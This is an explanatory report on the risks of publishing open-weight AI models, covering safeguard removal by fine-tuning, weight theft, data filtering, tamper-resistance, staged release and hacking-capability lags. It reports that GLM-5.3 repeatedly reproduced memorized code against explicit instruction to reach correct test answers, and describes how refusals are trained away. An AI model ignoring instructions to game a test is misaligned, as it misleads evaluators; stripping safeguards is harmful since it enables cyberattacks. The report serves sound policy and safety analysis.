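A better test would use one model from one developer. Testers could send the same dangerous requests to GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own service, to an unaltered copy on their own machines, and to a copy retrained not to refuse. If the service blocked 80% of the requests, the unaltered copy 30% and the retrained copy none, Z.ai's filters would account for 50 percentage points and its refusal training for 30. A criminal willing to retrain the model would avoid both. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers only an unaltered copy.

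Such a test would probably give very different results for different companies. Publishing a model removes most of the protection its developer built around it, so more is lost when the developer was careful. By FAR.AI's figures, releasing the weights of Grok 4.5 would save an attacker less than $300 on finding a jailbreak, while releasing those of Fable 5 would save at least $14,000. In both cases, the attacker would also escape monitoring and account bans. The case for keeping a model closed is therefore strongest when its developer protects it well.

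### Stolen weights and copied abilities

A closed model's safeguards also depend on keeping its weights secret. Theft would remove those safeguards as surely as publication does. A government that stole a model might keep it secret, in which case far fewer people could misuse it than if the developer had published it, but defenders would get no warning and no copy to study. If the thief later leaked the weights, the result would be much like an open release, except that nobody would have prepared for it.

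The danger from theft may be greatest for the models that developers consider too risky to publish. When CAISI tested models' ability to write attack code, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with its outer filters switched off, scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. If a model like Mythos had a 3% chance of being stolen each year (an invented figure), the chance over three years would be about 9%. Even a small yearly risk adds up, so a developer can't guarantee that a closed model will stay closed. The damage from a theft would depend partly on whether open models had caught up by then.

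People may also be able to copy a closed model's abilities by distillation, without stealing its weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of partly distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The suspicion is unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios' request for comment. If the researchers are right, anyone can already download a model with some of the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic protect with filters and monitoring, and run it without those safeguards.

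## Whether lasting safeguards can be built into an open model

If developers could build lasting protection into a model's weights, every copy would have it, and much of the difference in risk between open and closed models would disappear. They have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data and training models to resist later alteration. Staged release gives developers and defenders some time before everyone has the weights, but it doesn't build any protection into them.

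### Leaving dangerous material out

Fine-tuning can easily restore an ability that a model was trained not to use. If the model's training data didn't cover the subject, an attacker has to train the model on it, which takes suitable texts and enough expertise to choose them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text, and for others they first removed biology texts that might help someone make a weapon.

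The full filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the more than 90% of documents that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, and many of them were harmless.

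The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

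O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers, as an attacker might. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training (each step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, as an innocent user might do, didn't weaken the protection either.

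The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily continue for longer, and think the real obstacle would be finding good training material. The harmless biology texts they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. A collection of truly dangerous texts might be harder to assemble, which would stop most amateurs but probably not a government.

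### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text, prevented the models from using the summaries in this way. But no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

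How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who has already found the right paper can read it without AI. A capable model might still help by searching many papers and combining what it finds. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field searches that field's papers less well than one that has it.

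Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed insulting and otherwise harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on particular documents. They also trained models on false biology, but this did little to suppress the models' knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

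OpenAI's experience with a much larger model was less encouraging. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025, the company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets in the training mix. It then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without this reduction, to stop refusing requests. The two models did about equally well on biology. One likely reason is that halving leaves too much behind, since a fact that appears in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500.

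Casper and colleagues conclude that results depend on how a developer filters, and removing an entire field of science works better than removing a niche topic. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still rank filtering among the most durable defences available. They also describe newer attempts to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the release. Researchers have so far made this work only at small scale.

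*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues, with mathematical proofs, that taking information out of a model does not guarantee that it will resist alteration. A model that lacks a fact may still learn it quickly because it understands related subjects. Developers therefore have to test how fast a filtered model learns, as well as what it knows.

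### Filtering out hacking

Moonshot AI tried to guard against cyberattacks by filtering the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, removing cyberattack material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

This is a weak result for safety. Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Filtering cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and the released model was still more than twice as successful as the old one. In O'Brien and colleagues' hardest biology test, by contrast, filtering reduced the models' performance to chance level.

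Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because it overlaps with skills that customers want. A programmer fixing a flaw needs to understand how it works, as does an attacker exploiting it. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would also have to remove a great deal about programming, and few people would choose the resulting model. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of data filtering.

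The 81% is also for the model as Moonshot made it. Anyone with the weights can train it on the missing material, much of which security researchers publish openly. Moonshot accepted a measurable loss of ability for safety, and a lower score may mean unskilled users fail more often. But a skilled attacker can try again or do the difficult part by hand.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to build safeguards into a model that has already been trained. In one method, they fine-tune a copy of the model to give harmful answers, adjust the original so that the same fine-tuning works less well, and repeat. Circuit breaking, described above, is another method. "Unlearning" methods try to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject.

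Developers of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues describe unlearning as hiding knowledge more than removing it and cite work that recovered the knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

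*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack that left most of its abilities intact.

A defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome enough to deter people. But suppose a defence raised the cost of removing a model's refusals from $100 to $100,000. Almost every individual attacker would give up, but if one well-funded group paid and then published the altered model, everyone else could download it for free. The defence therefore has to deter the richest attacker who might share the result, while a closed model's filters have to stop each attacker separately.

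### Testing the worst case before release

Since safeguards may not survive, a developer can assess what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and kept the altered weights to itself.

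In the study, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. This left the model's other abilities intact. For biology, OpenAI also taught the model to browse the web while reasoning, and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted errors.

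OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 trained not to refuse, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI reasoned that if the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below that level too.

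| Biology test | What the model had to do | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that experts seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
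| TroubleshootingBench | Explain why an experiment went wrong, using unpublished instructions | Worse | Clearly better |

In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a small amount of biological capability to what was freely available. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that even the altered model fell short of "High", and OpenAI published the weights.

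If anything, the comparison exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to other open models, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same harmful training. They might have matched gpt-oss if it had. But OpenAI's training sets were fairly small and its tools simple, and a later attacker may have better ones. The tests also measured knowledge and reasoning but not whether a novice could grow, handle and spread a pathogen, so they are indirect evidence about the risk of an attack.

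METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR judged that five of its six most urgent points had led to changes. In the sixth, METR asked what results would make OpenAI classify a model as "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it would not show them to METR.

That omission matters because the whole argument depends on o3 being below the threshold. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert standard on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close either model was to the threshold. METR's non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve its report, though METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI didn't ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise.

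### How far a worst case can move

In the hacking half of OpenAI's study, harmful training added little to gpt-oss's abilities. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss already complied with hacking requests, and that it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that OpenAI had already tried to train away.

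A year later, Z.ai got a very different result from further training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so in principle someone else with enough skill and money could have done the same. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, which included AI agents that built large numbers of practice tasks for the model. Still, a worst-case study of GLM-5.2 that assumed a weaker attacker would have greatly underestimated what the model could be trained to do.

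Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the attacker before testing, including technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Readers could then see why two studies disagree about how dangerous a model is. Zhang also quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

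Such tests have become harder to pass convincingly as models improve. Zhang notes that in the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The gpt-oss results, from August 2025, give little reassurance about late-2026 models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might one day reach the "High" level.

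### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried another kind of protection in August 2026, when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The company had trained the model to find software flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than expected. KIberblick reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the number of ExploitGym tasks the model solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130.

Delaying a release can help a developer decide whether to publish the model at all. The security partners who test it first may find a danger that the company missed while the company can still stop the release. This protects the public only if a bad result would lead to a longer delay or a cancellation. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, say that a developer should suspend any release that crosses a "red line". Suspending a release will be harder for a firm that has promised its customers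 a date.

Time can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. If a defender finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker who later downloads the same model gains nothing from finding it. But two weeks is a short head start. If partners find 100 serious flaws in that time and software makers need a month to repair most of them, most will still be open when the weights are released. Hospitals and other users may then take months to install the repairs. In biology, two weeks would achieve almost nothing, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

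The extra time seems to have done little for GLM-5.3's refusals, since simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards in Anthropic's later tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also vet the users of their best hacking models, but they haven't set an end date for the vetting. A delay before publication can lower the risk of the first weeks, but its effect on later risk depends on what people repair in the meantime.

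### The problems that remain open

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, in five groups.

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and very large datasets; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data |
| Resistance to alteration | How to make unlearning last; how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it using dangerous information that a user supplies |
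| Tests on altered models | How to build reliable standard tests; which alterations belong in a worst case; how to find the most revealing attacks and defences at a reasonable cost; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to stop users reconstructing parts of a model that the developer withholds; how to make divided models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
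| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark survives alteration; how to work out which models descend from which; how to prove affordably how a developer trained a model |

Some proposals for staged release would let developers keep part of the control they lose on publication. A developer could publish most of a model and run the remaining layers on its own servers. Everyone would then need the developer's servers to use the model, and the developer could refuse service. But the two parts have to exchange data for every word the model writes, which slows it down, and users might learn to imitate the missing layers. Encryption could in theory let people hold a whole model that runs only with the developer's permission, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Casper and colleagues treat both schemes as steps toward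 full release, because a model that its users can't run independently is not really open.

Tracing could help researchers judge whether a release had done harm, and help hosting sites find altered versions that break their rules, but it can't stop anyone from misusing a model.

Casper and colleagues examined ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025 and found that developers reported little work on most of these problems. For six models, developers at least briefly described choosing training data for safety. They reported tests of deliberate alteration only for gpt-oss, and none of the ten reports mentioned training against alteration, staged release or tracing. A company may do such work without describing it, and Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 was one of the ten, has since staged the release of GLM-5.3. But Casper and colleagues see little commercial incentive for private developers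 to build strong safeguards into open models. Some major developers also hinder good-faith safety tests by others through licence terms or technical barriers.

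## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the delay is worth

An open-weight release adds the most risk when the model performs nearly as well as the best closed models, and less if defenders have had time to use those closed models first. The capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs as well.

### General ability in December 2026

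In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag on 3 December 2026. He counted back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time.

When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed closed models by 175 days at its release on 1 December. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the lag has not shrunk steadily.

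The lag also grows between releases. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models, but it was 29 days older, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. The lag at release measures how soon anyone could download a model with a given ability. The later figure is more useful to a customer choosing a model that day.

Mozilla used METR data to measure the lag by the length of task a model can complete half the time. In September 2026 it found that open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months, so this lag meant they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). The length for open models doubled every 3.9 months, and if both rates continued, they would catch up in about 11 months. But Lambert expected in April that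 the best open models would soon fall further behind in general ability.

### The British and American hacking tests

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how useful it would be for misuse, especially when its developer has trained it for hacking or, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered hacking material out of its training data. In July 2026 AISI published a direct comparison of models' hacking ability, using short tasks and long simulated attacks.

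The 70 short tasks covered skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI designed 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for those with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

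The main simulated attack, The Last Ones, takes place on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when it was new.

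AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag is for GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finished the attack might still fail against a well-protected company.

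CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI combined results from several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so an even chance would become odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

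The gap varied widely between individual tests, as these percentage scores show.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
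| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored nearly as high as Mythos Preview on the science questions, but Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on PortBench.

### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out in July. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

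Kimi K3's 32% score came entirely from credit for partial progress. It did not reach the last and most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 on average.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed all the steps, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

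A month later Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) in 410 attempts, a success rate of about 12%. Claude Mythos Preview produced 56, which would be about 14% if it had the same number of attempts. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

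Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government bodies also found that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These findings make Anthropic's result more believable, though GLM-5.3 could be twice as good as GLM-5.2 and still be well behind Mythos.

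AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview in at least one important skill, writing exploits.

GLM-5.3 did less well at longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular first saw similar progress from a closed model with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. An index of several hacking tests compiled by the research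 organisation Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of open models' lag behind closed ones in 2026 range from about two to seven months, depending on the model and the test. The figure for Fasano and colleagues' test is the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

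| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
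| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Writing exploits | Almost 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of the variation. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). This test alone suggests no lag. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, and a company can catch up in one skill much faster than in all of them.

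Old tests can make the lag look too small. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, so all models shouldn't be judged by one fixed set. Once the best closed models answer nearly everything correctly, they have little room to raise their scores, and open models can catch up on the test while still falling behind at harder work. The science questions in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 are probably close to this point, since every model in the table above scored more than 90%.

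Testers also put different amounts of effort into improving a model's performance. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A criminal who spends weeks building tools around a model, open or closed, may get more from it than either institute did, but the developer of a closed model can cut off the criminal's access.

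Even on the same test, a model can get different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment but 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. That difference is small compared with the gap to Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, but it would matter a lot when comparing two models only a few points apart.

Some models do well on tests partly because they have memorized some of the material. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open source programs. A review found that memorized code had helped in about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some of these runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found, so GLM-5.3 might have succeeded in some of them without it.

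A model that has memorized the original program can find an added flaw by comparing the two versions. The test is therefore probably a poor measure of how well a model finds unknown flaws in real software, where the memorized version would contain the flaw too. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this comparison, because the model has already memorized the code. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorized code, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach correct answers.

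Irregular saw closed models use remembered code too, so prior exposure to a test may exaggerate the abilities of both open and closed models without changing the measured lag between them. But the measured lag changes if one developer's training data covered the test better than another's. CAISI's PortBench avoids some of this problem because CAISI has never published it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

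Training an open model on a closed model's answers (distillation) can shorten the lag, and it may help most on the kinds of task those answers cover. The open model could then match the closed one on a popular test without being as good at unfamiliar work. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert says open models have been better at keeping pace on important benchmarks than at handling varied work reliably, and thinks distillation contributes to this, but not necessarily very much. The effect of distillation on any one measurement is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose which models' answers they used.

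The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. Lambert's April essay put it at 6 to 18 months, counting from when a closed laboratory first had an ability internally. AISI counts from a model's release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it five months after that release, the lag is eight months by Lambert's method and five by AISI's. Outside defenders get the extra three months only if the company lets them use the model during that time.

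### Whether running costs keep attackers out

The danger from an open model as capable as Mythos would depend mainly on how many attackers could afford to run it. Lambert argued in April that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, when the largest open models had about 1 trillion. At that size, running it would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to rely on the exact figures, but concluded that such a model would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

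GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, is much smaller. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as built on the same base of about 700 billion parameters as GLM-5.2. That is less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that uses about one byte per parameter. In that form, GLM-5.3 would take up roughly 750 gigabytes, which would just about fit on ten 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At Lambert's rate of about $100 per chip per day, the chips would cost about $1,000 a day, which most teenagers could not afford but a criminal group expecting a large ransom could.

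An attacker can also pay a hosting company per use. AISI compared the costs of closed and open models using the developers' advertised prices.

| Work | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the simulated attack | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One attempt at the simulated attack | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
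| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

For $10,000, Lambert's estimate for a single day, someone could make about 217 attempts at the simulated attack with GLM-5.2, but none of AISI's ten attempts with that model finished it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was even cheaper but made less progress.

In Anthropic's tests, Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable exploit for Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to an AI-written summary by Le Fil IA (2026) of an article in The Decoder. The full GLM-5.3 succeeded about once in every eight attempts in Anthropic's count. If an attacker using Flash also needed eight attempts, at $20.40 each, the total would still be only $163.

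Low prices also make up for some unreliability, because attackers can afford more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, seven attempts would be more likely than not to produce at least one success. Repeated attempts are riskier for the attacker in a real network, because any one of them may alert the defenders.

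These figures seriously weaken Lambert's argument. But an attacker who wants to avoid a hosting company's monitoring has to rent or own the hardware and pay for it even when it sits idle. It also takes some skill to set up the hardware and to build the software that lets a model use hacking tools, which Lambert counted as a separate obstacle. Cost and difficulty may therefore still deter casual attackers, but they are unlikely to stop an organised group.

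By late October, Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had made Mythos seem so dangerous. Lambert still expected, somewhat nervously, that open models would speed up existing trends in computer security rather than suddenly transform it. One reason is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal with the same exploit would still have to get people to visit the site.

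### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time" because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals have an equally good model without safeguards. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview partly for this reason. According to Fasano and colleagues, the trusted organisations that received it found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The value of the delay depends on how quickly such flaws are fixed, since finding them doesn't protect anyone by itself.

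An invented example shows how much a few months might matter. Suppose a new closed model exposes 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, so that 1,000 × 0.5^(*t*/3) are left after *t* months. If an equally capable open model arrives after 8 months, the middle of AISI's range for most of 2025, about 160 flaws remain. If it arrives two and a half months sooner, at the middle of the 2026 range, about 280 remain, which gives attackers about 78% more flaws to use.

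The example assumes that every flaw is equally easy to fix, but defenders may quickly repair a widely used browser and never repair an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has closed. If a fifth of the flaws were impossible to fix and defenders repaired the rest at the same rate as before, 33% would remain after 8 months and 42% after 5.5. The longer delay would still help, but much of the danger would remain however long it lasted. In April, Lambert said a major source of uncertainty was how much people could fix with months of private access to Mythos, and what would never get fixed.

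It also leaves out new flaws. Programmers keep writing faulty code, and each new closed model may find problems that earlier ones missed, so the total could rise even while defenders fix the first 1,000. And it counts all flaws equally, although an attacker may need only one well-placed flaw.

A patch can even help attackers for a while, because it shows what was wrong with the old software. ExploitBench gives models the patch for each flaw for this reason, and a real attacker can study published patches too. A patch protects only people who have installed it, so a better version of the example would count the computers still running vulnerable software rather than the flaws that have patches.

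Those who can use the closed models also benefit most from the delay. A large software company with early access can spend months searching its own code for flaws, while a small charity may have to wait for its suppliers to act. If attackers steal a closed model or get past its safeguards, they gain its capabilities before an open model matches them, so the time to prepare is shorter than the measured lag.

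An open model far behind the best closed ones can still do harm, because some targets are easy to attack. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading closed models in July, but it could still sometimes compromise a weakly defended network. A better closed model would widen that gap, but it wouldn't make a small company with such a network any safer unless someone used it to help protect the company.

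## What recorded misuse and accidents show

Recorded incidents show what people and AI agents have done with AI models, whereas tests measure what the models can do. Many of the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved closed models. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that open weights are riskier, because the developer of a closed model can see how people misuse it, while nobody can see what a criminal does with an open model on their own computer.

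### The espionage campaign run with Claude

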